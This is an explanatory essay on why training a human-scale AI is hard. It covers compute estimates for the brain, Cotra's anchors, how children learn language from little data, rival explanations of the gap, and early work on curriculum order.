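# Why a human-scale AI is hard to train: what to train it on, how far the training carries, and what each attempt costs

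## The argument and the terms it needs

A human-scale AI is an AI system whose size or training computation is comparable to estimates for one human brain or one human lifetime. The term describes scale, not ability. A large company can now pay for roughly this much computation, but a common argument in writing on AI progress gives reasons to doubt that this is enough to produce a human-like mind: someone must also know what to train the system on, training on the wrong things produces a system that fails in unfamiliar situations, and finding the right things takes expensive trials.

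To judge the argument one needs a rough idea of how AI systems come by their abilities.

### How training works

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions that pass numbers through layers of simple units. The strengths of the connections between those units are the network's parameters, or weights. Nobody sets them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that an algorithm adjusts them when the network makes mistakes, and that the network comes to recognize patterns through these adjustments.

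The algorithm needs a measure of error. This is the loss, L, a single number that is high when the network's output is bad and low when it is good. For each parameter the algorithm calculates the gradient, which is how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters and η for the step size. Gradient descent repeats this step over many examples, and its only objective is to lower the loss on them. If a network learns some chemistry, that is because knowing chemistry lowered the loss.

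Pretraining is the first phase of training a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Tokens are words or parts of words. Given the sentence "She put the kettle on to make a cup of tea" up to "of", the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. If "tea" got a probability of 0.05, the loss is about 3.0. If further adjustments to the model raise that probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.7. According to *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), after pretraining alone a model can produce grammatical sentences, make predictions that fit real-world knowledge and, with the right prompt, answer questions and behave in ways that resemble reasoning.

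Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, and the algorithm adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of fixing a software bug so that the tests pass. The environment is the setting the model acts in, including the actions it can take and their effects. In this example, it is a copy of the code and the tools to read, edit and run it. The task is one objective within the environment, here fixing the bug. The grader is the procedure that scores an attempt, here by running the tests. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the first look at the code to the final edit.

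A talk in the AI Engineer series describes how the common methods turn scores into learning. They subtract a baseline from the reward for each rollout and use the difference to adjust the weights slightly. Suppose the model makes 64 rollouts at the bug, two of them pass (reward 1) and the rest fail (reward 0), and the baseline is the average reward, about 0.03. Each success then counts for +0.97 and each failure for −0.03, so the update makes the successful sequences of actions noticeably more probable. If all 64 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing, so even a sound task can be useless for a given model at a given moment. For this reason, the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks at which the current model succeeds at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts.

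Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six FLOP per parameter per token, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### The five premises

With these terms the argument can take a more exact form.

1. Enough computation for a human-scale system is available, or nearly so.
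2. What a general-purpose network becomes depends mostly on what people train it on.
3. Nobody knows which data and environments yield general, human-like cognition.
4. Training on the wrong ones gives skill that fails outside familiar situations.
5. Developers can find the right ones only by trial, and trials are costly.

Conclusion: the bottleneck is knowing what to train on.

Premise 1 rests on multiplying a brain's computation per second by the number of seconds a person has lived. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, then by the age of thirty-two, or about 10⁹ seconds, a lifetime of learning comes to 10²⁴ FLOP, less than the pretraining run in the example above. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* discusses this figure and why Ajeya Cotra, who made a well-known forecast of AI progress, gave it little weight. Cotra reasoned that even if training needed about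 a thousand times a lifetime's computation, there would have been a large chance of building a transformative model, one that remakes the economy, for between $30 million and $1 billion. Many companies had that much money, and none had built one. A defender of the five premises could reply that the companies could buy the computation but did not know what to use it on. That is a fair reply, but it does not single out training material, since a company with the wrong learning algorithm would also have failed. Daniel Dewey was more hopeful about scale in the older *Fermi estimate of future training runs*, and saw a reasonable chance that foreseeable runs would be large enough to match people on "all but the most difficult-to-train tasks".

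The evidence for premise 2 comes largely from comparisons that change the training text but keep the network the same. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports runs by the chip company Nvidia, each training a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. Models trained on three different collections of web text averaged 60.1, 57.0 and 53.2 on ten tests. This seven-point spread is larger than the gain from Canon layers, the change to the network's design that the paper proposes. The paper also cites earlier work in the series showing that phrasing matters. After seeing a fact 100 times in the same words, a model often could not use it, for instance to answer a question about it, but it could when the researchers rewrote the fact in varied forms.

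*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) extends the point to whole generations of models. Qwen3, a Chinese model, trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, whereas Meta's earlier Llama 2 trained mostly on random web pages. Llama 2 would probably still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests models on those. Epoch AI agrees that better data may account for most of what researchers have measured as progress in software, but also reports that much of the gain may come from a handful of changes to algorithms that help only at large scale. A gain of a few points on a test average also shows only that data matter a good deal, not that they determine what kind of mind results.

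Premise 3 is easy to overlook in pretraining, where developers can take nearly all the text there is. It is harder to avoid in RL, where people have to choose what to train on, as OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research group Forethought, distinguishes shortages of quantity (more of what one already has), quality (better demonstrations of the same skills) and coverage (skills that the data do not show at all). A developer may own thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how an analyst built one. Code is abundant, but examples of good judgment about which research to pursue are rare. Premise 3 is mainly a claim about coverage. On a modest reading, which is hard to deny, nobody can list in advance the data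 and environments that would suffice. On a more ambitious reading, nobody has found a sufficient mixture even by luck. People who think general intelligence has already arrived dispute the ambitious reading.

Premise 4 concerns failures under distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it meets in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current abilities "jagged": systems do very well on difficult tests but do poorly on basic tasks, unfamiliar interfaces or languages that are scarce in their training data. Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, writes in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that "AI researchers solve domains when we focus on them, not really by accident." He grants that skill sometimes spreads to new domains, but finds the spread messy to track. The argument depends on how often this happens. If training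 on plentiful tasks reliably improved performance on scarce ones, few choices of training task would be wrong, and not knowing the right ones would do little harm.

That possibility also bears on premise 5. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that systems can learn to handle odd cases, but often only by doing real work inside organizations, and that this limits the speed of progress. Cotra asks in reply whether better transfer from domains with plentiful data might remove that need. Without such transfer, training is expensive. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a leading system built from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. RL tasks cost extra, commonly $200 to $2,000 each according to Barber and Denain.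 But in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel points out that a developer can spread the cost of teaching a skill over billions of later sessions, so even a very inefficient way of teaching it can be worth the money. Premise 5 can therefore be true while developers continue to cover one common task after another at a profit.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

This argument must now be tested against very capable AI systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. It also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions, but only 62.7% with the test organizers' standard harness, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. In November, AI systems helped produce a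 machine-verified proof of the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis, though people still set the research agenda, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had still listed mathematics that requires novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. Anyone who still defends the five premises must therefore apply them to something other than the difficulty of the problems AI can solve.

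### Three rival diagnoses

If today's systems still fall short of human-like cognition, the reason may be that we don't know what to train them on, but there are two other possible explanations. Some people deny that the systems fall short.

The simplest alternative explanation is that developers still have too little compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Alex Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company had a "line of sight to much better models", and defended vast spending to get there. If compute is what's lacking, training larger systems on the present mixture of data and environments should close the gap. If the mixture itself is the problem, larger systems should get better at what they already do well but keep their odd weaknesses.

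Data and computation are harder to separate in practice, because RL partly turns computation into data. Patel describes RL as using computation and a grader to find good examples, which the model then learns to imitate. More computation produces more of these examples, but it doesn't provide the grader, and it doesn't help when the model never succeeds by chance, so someone still has to decide what the tasks are.

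A more serious rival explanation is that the learning algorithm is wrong. People pick up a new job from a modest amount of messy experience that nobody designed for teaching, so the search for the perfect set of environments may be a way to compensate for a poor learning algorithm. Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, there is no point in building environments now to teach them how to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes a remedy that changes how the network learns, with no special choice of what it learns from. It would train models with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps, with a step size that repeatedly rises and falls, in the hope that they will generalize properly.

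Forethought makes the most careful case of this kind. It grants that trained networks generalize badly, so that a network trained on chess is poor at Go, but argues that learning algorithms generalize well, since the one behind DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered both games. If AI systems became good enough at AI research to invent an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person, developers would no longer need millions of examples of every job. They might be able to collect the data they did need in a few months, so data shortages would slow progress but not stop it.

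This seems right, but it leaves out an earlier step. The AI systems meant to invent the better algorithm must first become good at research through present methods. Forethought concedes that this may require data for most parts of a researcher's work, because what models learn in RL still carries over only to a limited extent. The five premises could be true for that stage even if the algorithm diagnosis is true in the long run. The real disagreement is over how specific a good learner's training material has to be. A child, for example, needs some kind of upbringing, but a very wide range of upbringings is good enough.

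Finally, there may be no bottleneck. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. The philosophy site Daily Nous quotes them as writing that "by reasonable standards… we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent". After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, each made a similar claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. Much of the dispute is about what counts as general intelligence. If it means expert performance across a wide range of intellectual work, the case that AI already has it is strong, and next-word prediction followed by RL was good enough training. If it means learning an unfamiliar job about as quickly and dependably as a person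 does, results in mathematics leave the question open.

Bob McGrew, formerly head of research at OpenAI, holds a milder version of the view. He argues in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that the fundamentals are in place: the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), pretraining at scale, and reasoning. Even if he is right, most of the remaining work may be finding out, at considerable expense, what to train on.

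## How much computation and data a human mind takes

The first premise is that developers have enough computation for a human-scale system. Checking it requires an estimate of how much computation the brain does. All such estimates are indirect, because neuroscientists do not yet know how the brain processes information.

### The brain in FLOP

Cotra and Dewey both relied on Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) asks how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer to perform any task a human brain can. His main method counts the signals that pass between neurons. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections called synapses. He finds it most plausible that a neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second,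 so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. A computer might need 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, which gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks the changes that make up learning probably fit within this range too, and that slower or rarer kinds of signal add little, though he regards much of this as open.

As a check, Carlsmith also scales up from the retina, which engineers can partly imitate. The roboticist Hans Moravec put the retina's work at 10⁹ calculations per second, assuming that it only detects edges and motion. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully use roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times bigger than the retina, depending on whether you compare mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so this method gives anything from 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP per second.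 That range is so wide that it is hardly a test of the first estimate. Carlsmith takes the higher figures as weak evidence that his main range is too low.

Overall, he judges that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many would be enough for another bridge, though a better design might use fewer. The estimate also assumes the right software, which he warns "may be very hard to create".

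This rate gives the lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP, which Carlsmith's main range widens to between 10²² and 10²⁶. AI developers passed the central figure some time ago. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, fell short of it, taking about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, or a third of a lifetime, according to *Fermi estimate of future training runs*. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ by Epoch AI's estimate. The highest estimate is now about 9.4 × 10²⁶, for GPT-6 Astra, in the Epoch AI figures that Our World in Data published on December 2, 2026. That is about 940 lifetimes at the central figure and about nine at the top of the main range.

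These estimates are rough. About half of the models that Epoch AI calls notable have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that where Epoch AI labels an estimate speculative, the true value could plausibly be 31 times higher or lower. But even if Astra's figure were 31 times too high, its training would still have used about 30 lifetimes of computation. Some leading systems also used less. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic recently disclosed that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. A reply to that post points out that the wording doesn't rule out the company's largest models having used more. Bigger runs also don't always produce better models. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training computation than its predecessor GPT-4.5,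 excluding the experiments that led up to the final run.

"Human-scale" therefore needs two definitions. A system is human-scale in training if its training took at least about 10²⁴ FLOP, a threshold that could be off by a factor of a hundred either way. It is human-scale in size if it has about as many parameters as the brain has synapses. The largest models easily meet the first definition but probably not the second. A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong compares the brain's roughly 150 trillion synapses with the rumored size of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and finds the brain about 15 times larger. Nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is worth, though, so the comparison could be badly wrong in either direction. For training computation, the first premise is true on any estimate that Carlsmith considers likely. But if the brain needs 10²¹ FLOP per second, a lifetime would take 10³⁰ FLOP,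 and the largest training run would fall short by a factor of about a thousand.

### Cotra's anchors

The computation in one human lifetime would be enough to train a human-scale AI only if a network learned as efficiently as a person. In a 2020 report, Cotra tried to allow for the possibility that it would learn less efficiently. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of the time, working from several biological quantities she called anchors.

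Cotra's lifetime anchor starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and multiplies it by a factor centered on 1,000, to account for computers being less efficient than brains. This gives about 10²⁷ FLOP. According to *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, one reason for the factor was that many models already needed far more data than a person takes in during a lifetime. Another was a comparison in which human technologies usually took thousands of times more energy to make than their natural counterparts. She gave this anchor a weight of only 5%.

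She put most of her weight on the neural-network anchor, which uses the brain only to set the size of the model. The amount of training then comes from experiments on how much data artificial networks need as they grow. In simplified form,

training FLOP ≈ F × H × D

Here F is the computation the model does in each second of its own running time, and D is the number of data points it needs. H is the effective horizon length, which is how long the model must run, in seconds of its own time, before anyone can tell whether a change improved it. H is about a second for predicting the next word and might be months for running a company. A model with 10¹⁵ parameters that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per second needs about 10¹⁴ data points, so training it takes roughly H × 10³⁰ FLOP. Cotra considered horizons from about one second to 10⁹ seconds, or about a human generation.

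The evolution anchor gives the highest estimate, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. It counts the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons, because developers might have to repeat evolution's whole search.

| Quantity | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ |
| One human lifetime, central estimate | 10²⁴ |
| One human lifetime, main range | 10²² to 10²⁶ |
| Training GPT-6 Astra (2026), estimate | 9.4 × 10²⁶ |
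| Cotra's lifetime anchor, center | 10²⁷ |
| Neural-network anchor, one-second horizon | 10³⁰ |
| Neural-network anchor, horizon of a generation | 10³⁹ |
| Evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ |

The formula for the neural-network anchor counts data points, and their content affects the result only through H. The choice of training material can therefore change Cotra's estimate by up to nine orders of magnitude. If short and plentiful tasks such as next-word prediction are enough, H stays close to one second. If a model acquires the important abilities only by attempting tasks that take months, the computation required goes up by a factor of millions. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* quotes a passage in which Cotra leaned toward long horizons, "because we may need to select for abilities that evolution optimized for". Dewey's version of the calculation put the requirement at between 10¹²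 and 10²⁶ data points, and he noted that people could label or grade only a tiny fraction of them.

Cotra moved toward shorter horizons in a 2022 update, partly because training on short tasks had come to seem more promising. This helped bring her median date for transformative AI forward from about 2050 to about 2040. Later results support the shift to shorter horizons. Astra's training used about a thousandth of the computation that the neural-network anchor requires even at a one-second horizon, and models of its class solve research problems in mathematics. The larger anchors were far too high for that kind of work. Astra's run also almost exactly matches the center of the lifetime anchor, but this may be a coincidence. Better algorithms have let each FLOP achieve more since 2020, and it isn't clear that Astra is transformative in Cotra's sense.

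In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, objects to how Cotra used the lifetime figure. He argues that if human intelligence comes from an undiscovered learning algorithm fundamentally different from deep learning, the figure applies only to that algorithm and doesn't indicate what today's networks need. The failure of rich companies to build a transformative model would then not be evidence against the figure.

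Byrnes also thinks the factor of 1,000 should be less than one, because Carlsmith's figure is for a computer that imitates neurons, which is a roundabout way to run the brain's algorithm. He compares it to multiplying two numbers on a laptop by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. One line of code containing a sine function could replace a circuit of thirty neurons that produces a steady rhythm. He concludes that once people understood the brain's algorithm, training could plausibly cost less than $10 million.

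All of this depends on assumptions that Byrnes lists at the start and says he does not fully believe. If they are right, they count against the five-premise argument, because Byrnes expects the training material to be easy to find. He thinks videos, books and virtual environments would be enough, with a little practice in the physical world at the end. On his view, the first premise is true but the conclusion is false, because the missing piece is the algorithm. Looking at how much data people need, and why, helps in choosing between his diagnosis and the one about training material.

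### A hundred million words

A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens. That is more than 100,000 times as much language, a far larger gap than the one in computation.

Part of the gap exists because the model learns much more than the child. Its training text covers law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages, while the child learns one or two languages and about a small part of the world. A fairer comparison is to train a network on as many words as a child encounters and test what it learns.

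The BabyLM Challenge, which started in 2023, has two main tracks that limit entrants to 10 million and 100 million words of training text (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026). Entrants may make up to ten passes over the text, with no limit on FLOP (*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, 2026). One of the main tests, BLiMP, presents pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar and checks whether the model gives the correct one a higher probability.

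Models trained on little text can do well on tests of this kind. The organizers reported that the winning entries of 2023 did better than models trained on trillions of words. In 2025 the best system on the language tests in the 10-million-word track was a model that learns by filling in hidden words, with a rule that changes which words it hides as training proceeds. Other strong entries also changed how a model learns from its text, by combining next-word prediction with filling in blanks. The organizers' call for the 2026 edition, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, which will help to show whether the earlier results were peculiar to English.

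Making the training text more child-like has helped less. *BabyBabelLM* (2025), a collection of training text in many languages, cites a finding that training on speech addressed to children does not consistently improve how well models learn grammar in English, French or German. If the way parents talk explained much of how children learn language from so little data, one would expect these models to show some advantage.

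The number of words a child encounters therefore seems to be enough, or nearly enough, for a network to learn most of the grammar in these tests. But a 12-year-old can also plan a day, follow a joke, explain how a bicycle works and learn a new board game from a friend. Success on BLiMP is very weak evidence that a network could learn to do any of this from 100 million words. The remaining gap between networks and children is mostly in such abilities, and people have proposed several explanations for it.

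### What people bring with them

The most familiar explanation is that evolution has already structured a newborn's brain, while an untrained network starts with random weights. The comparison may therefore be unfair.

An experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), which the LessWrong essay relies on, shows how much prior knowledge can matter. They had people play a simple platform game, then removed the cues that players usually use. Different versions turned meaningful objects into plain blocks, hid which surfaces would bear weight, or rotated the game so that gravity pulled sideways. When they masked the main object cues together, the time people took to finish rose from under two minutes to more than twenty. Similar changes mostly did not affect an RL agent, because it had never used that prior knowledge.

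This is good evidence that people learn new games quickly because they already know a great deal, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is innate. The players had spent years learning that ladders are for climbing and that falling is bad, and anything they learned in childhood counts as training data.

The size of the genome limits how much can be innate. The genome holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits, and the brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses. Even if every bit described the brain, there would be less than one ten-thousandth of a bit per synapse. The genome therefore cannot specify each connection individually, but it could encode something more compact, such as a general wiring plan, a learning rule, or a set of drives like curiosity and fear that determine what counts as a reward.

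There is some evidence from artificial networks that compact priors can be useful. The LessWrong essay describes work by Lee and colleagues (2026), who briefly trained a language model on patterns from cellular automata before training it on ordinary text. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change according to a simple rule, and the model had to infer a different rule for each pattern. About 160 million tokens of these meaningless patterns made later learning from text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, and helped more than the same kind of preparation with ten times as much web text. The result suggests that some of what a newborn brain has could be imitated with little computation, but a speedup of 1.6 is far smaller than 100,000.

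A good set of drives can also let an agent learn a task it otherwise couldn't. RL agents with a built-in reward for novelty learned to play games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the score almost never changes and ordinary agents fail. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human set, and developers would have to design or search for their own.

### What people take in

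Another explanation is that people don't learn from less data. A child hears few words but also spends thousands of hours seeing, hearing, touching and moving. A commenter on the LessWrong essay multiplies an estimate of 10⁹ bits per second for the senses by about 4 × 10⁸ waking seconds and gets an upper limit of 4 × 10¹⁷ bits. Even 20 trillion tokens at 20 bits each would come to only 4 × 10¹⁴ bits. The essay argues that a child's experience, counted in the tokens a multimodal model would use, plausibly matches or exceeds the largest training sets. On this view, a child learns what a dog is mainly by watching dogs and attaches the word to something already familiar, while a model trained only on text has to work out the meaning from other words.

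A good objection, from Gwern Branwen's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, is that raw sensory bandwidth means very little, because most of what the senses deliver is predictable from the moment before. Someone sitting in a room looking at a screen takes in an enormous number of bits but almost no new information. Attempts to measure a picture's content usually put it at a few hundred or a few thousand tokens.

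The other objection, which Byrnes raises in reply to the essay, is that people who are blind from birth are about as intelligent and capable as anyone else, except where sight is directly relevant. He says the same of people who are both deaf and blind, and he estimates that more than 99% of sensory data is visual. If visual data explained why people need so few words, blind children should need vastly more words than sighted ones. This seems close to decisive against the simple version of the bandwidth argument. It doesn't rule out a weaker version, in which some experience of a physical world is necessary but the amount hardly matters.

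Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) tested what a network can learn from a child's own view. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on its head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. This footage covers only about 1% of the child's waking life in that period. They trained a network with no innate knowledge of language to match each utterance the child heard to the scene it accompanied. Given a word and four pictures, the network picked the right picture about 62% of the time across 22 common objects, where guessing would give 25%.

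The study shows that a fairly ordinary learning method can connect words to things in a real child's experience. The achievement is modest, since a two-year-old knows far more than 22 nouns and uses them in sentences. A larger successor, the BabyView dataset, has hundreds of hours of such video from multiple families. Models trained on it improved with more video but did worse than models trained on curated collections, especially at vision. This suggests that a child's-eye view is not unusually good training material for today's networks.

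Children may need less data than language models because they choose what to learn from. They ask questions, drop things to see what happens, and wander off when they get bored, while a language model learns from whatever text comes next. In theory, a learner that picks the most informative example each time can need exponentially less data, which would more than close the gap. Gwern accepts the theory but doubts that it describes children, who watch the same video hundreds of times. His mother says he spent weeks running Mario into the first pit because he liked the sound effect. A child who looks idle may still be learning something that an adult cannot see, but that possibility makes the explanation hard to test.

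The idea has had some testing in language models. BabyLM has a track in which a small model learns by interacting with a larger one. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) tried both conversational training text and RL modeled on child development, but neither was enough to produce a model that communicates well. Small models may be too weak to benefit from choosing, so this is only slight evidence against the idea.

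A related suggestion is that common sense comes from having a body and handling objects. If so, training on robot data should improve a model's other abilities. Gwern reports no such transfer in Gato, DeepMind's 2022 system that controlled a robot arm and also handled text and games. Instead, robots now benefit from models trained on text and images. Byrnes also expects having a body to matter little, and points out that people used to the real world adapt to virtual reality very quickly.

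### How people learn

If people neither start with the answers nor receive much more information, they may learn better from each experience. Byrnes makes this case with driving, which a teenager learns in a few dozen hours. Critics answer that the teenager has already spent 16 years learning about roads, objects and other people. Byrnes replies that developers could give a machine the same head start by letting it spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then giving it 30 hours in a car. If any known general-purpose algorithm could learn to drive that way, he argues, someone would have done it, because it would be far easier than what self-driving companies do now.

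This argument is strong because it keeps the data fixed and varies only the learner. The essay's author disagrees in part. A network that drives a car has to fit on the car's computer, and Tesla's current hardware has room for about 32 billion parameters, less than a thousandth of the number of synapses in the brain. The author gives a 60% chance that a much larger network of a known type could drive with two years of varied driving experience, but agrees that some algorithmic ideas are missing.

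The most likely missing piece is model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to predict what its actions will do and then practices inside its own predictions. EfficientZero V2, a system of this type, scored above the human average on a set of Atari games after the equivalent of two hours of play on each. Dreamer 4 learned to collect diamonds in *Minecraft*, a task that takes thousands of steps, from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the game itself during training. According to the LessWrong essay, leading language models are not yet trained with anything equivalent.

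These systems use more computation so that they need less experience. Byrnes objects that this makes them less human-like than they appear. DeepMind's AlphaZero trained on 40 million games against itself. If 39,999,900 of those had taken place inside a learned model of the game, it would still have practiced for 40 million games. People can replay events in their heads too, but they mostly aren't paying attention to the world while they do it, so the replay takes up part of the same lifetime. His objection is fair when comparing these systems with people, but a developer who has little data and plenty of computation will be happy with the trade.

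There are two reasons to doubt that the brain has an exceptionally good algorithm. Gwern notes that none of the many biologically realistic learning rules proposed since 1949 has beaten backpropagation, the standard method of computing gradients in artificial networks. Human brains also look like enlarged primate brains, with no obvious new machinery. Both points are evidence against the brain having a better way of adjusting connections, but they are weaker evidence against it having a better overall system of drives, memory and planning, which is closer to what Byrnes has in mind.

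The remaining suggestion is size. Larger networks need less data to reach a given loss, and the brain is very large. One can check how far this goes with a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models in 2022 and Besiroglu and colleagues corrected in 2024:

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, should reach a loss of about 1.97. An infinitely large network, for which the middle term vanishes, could reach the same loss with about 190 billion tokens, roughly a seventh as many. Trained on 100 million words, or about 130 million tokens, even the infinite network would get no lower than about 4.1. At that loss, it would typically give the right token a probability of under 2%, compared with 14% for the first model. If the formula holds, size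 alone explains less than one of the five orders of magnitude.

The formula describes networks trained in the ordinary way, and it may not hold so far outside the range of the experiments. Gwern's proposal implies that it would not apply to a network trained differently. He suggests that current models use huge amounts of data to reduce errors from accidents of the sample, in exchange for systematic errors. Brains would make the opposite trade-off, with an enormous network that learns from a small, varied and heavily filtered set of experiences and makes large adjustments. These adjustments would keep moving the network away from solutions that only memorize, until it reached one that generalizes. Such a network would perform badly for most of its training and remember little of it, which Gwern connects with adults' inability to recall their early childhood.

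The idea connects many odd facts, but it has little direct support, and Gwern rates it "unlikely". He also gives some of the evidence against it. Many people function with brains much smaller than average, and children can recover remarkably well after losing half of the brain. If the brain's great size were the key to learning from little data, having a small brain or losing half of one would probably do more harm.

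### What a better curriculum could explain

Most of the evidence suggests that a better curriculum, meaning better material rather than a better order, would close only a small part of the gap.

Better use of text has brought useful but modest measured gains. Training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on that much new text. Yang and colleagues (2025) had a model write new documents related to those in its training set, and recovered up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have brought. These methods overlap, so one cannot simply multiply their savings. For teaching the same abilities, a tenfold saving from better material seems a reasonable guess, and a hundredfold saving would be generous. Either would be very valuable to a developer but would still leave a gap of at least a thousandfold. A developer could save much more by teaching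 only what a 12-year-old knows, but that saving would come from setting a smaller goal.

Children learn well with a wide range of upbringings, which is also evidence that a special curriculum doesn't explain how people learn from so little. The explanation must be something these childhoods all share, and the brain itself is the obvious candidate.

This favors Byrnes's diagnosis over the one about training material, at least as an account of people. Training material may still matter a lot for machines. A child can manage with almost any upbringing because the child is a good learner, but a network that learns less from each example may depend much more on which examples it gets. Developers who lack the brain's algorithm could therefore still have to find a curriculum that no child has needed.

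## What a curriculum is, and whether order matters

Developers may need a curriculum that no child has needed. People use the word "curriculum" for at least four things: the content a learner trains on, the order of that content, the learner's ability to act on its surroundings, and the feedback it gets.

For someone learning chess, the content is the positions and games she studies, and the order might put endings with few pieces before full games. She has the power to act if she plays games rather than only reading about them. Her feedback might be just the result of each game, or a coach might point out the move that lost it. A language model in pretraining has content and an order but no power to act, and its feedback is the next token. In RL it can act, but its feedback is often only whether the whole attempt passed. Most research on "curriculum learning" is about order, which is what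 "curriculum" means here.

### From Turing to a definition

Alan Turing (1950) estimated that sixty programmers working at his speed would need about fifty years to write a program that imitates an adult mind. He proposed instead writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He described an adult mind as the product of its initial state, its education and its other experience. He hoped the initial state would be simple, like a new notebook with "lots of blank sheets", and guessed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child.

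Turing had little to say about order. He wondered whether to begin with chess or with naming things in English, and thought people should try both. He was more definite about action and feedback. He took Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education can succeed if teacher and pupil can somehow communicate in both directions. He also argued that rewards and punishments can be only part of teaching, because the information they carry cannot exceed their number. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before finding it, so the teacher also needs a richer channel, such as language.

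The same limit applies to RL with a pass-or-fail grader. Each result carries at most one bit, and if the model passes only 2% of the time, it carries about 0.14 bits on average, for an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens. Pretraining generally provides more information because it corrects the model at every token.

The best-known early case for order is Jeffrey Elman's *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993). Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in an artificial language. Some sentences were simple, and others had clauses inside them, such as "boys who chase dogs see girls", so the network had to remember a noun across several words to get the verb right. When he trained it on the full language from the start, it failed. He then trained it in five phases, starting with 10,000 simple sentences and replacing 2,500 of them with complex ones in each later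 phase, until no simple ones remained. This time it learned the grammar and could apply it to new sentences.

Elman got the same result without sorting the sentences. He used the full language throughout, but at first erased the network's memory after every three or four words, then gradually let it remember more. With such a short memory, the network could learn only from short sentences and fragments. He thought simple material worked because it taught the network basic distinctions, such as noun and verb or singular and plural, which then narrowed the search when it reached harder sentences.

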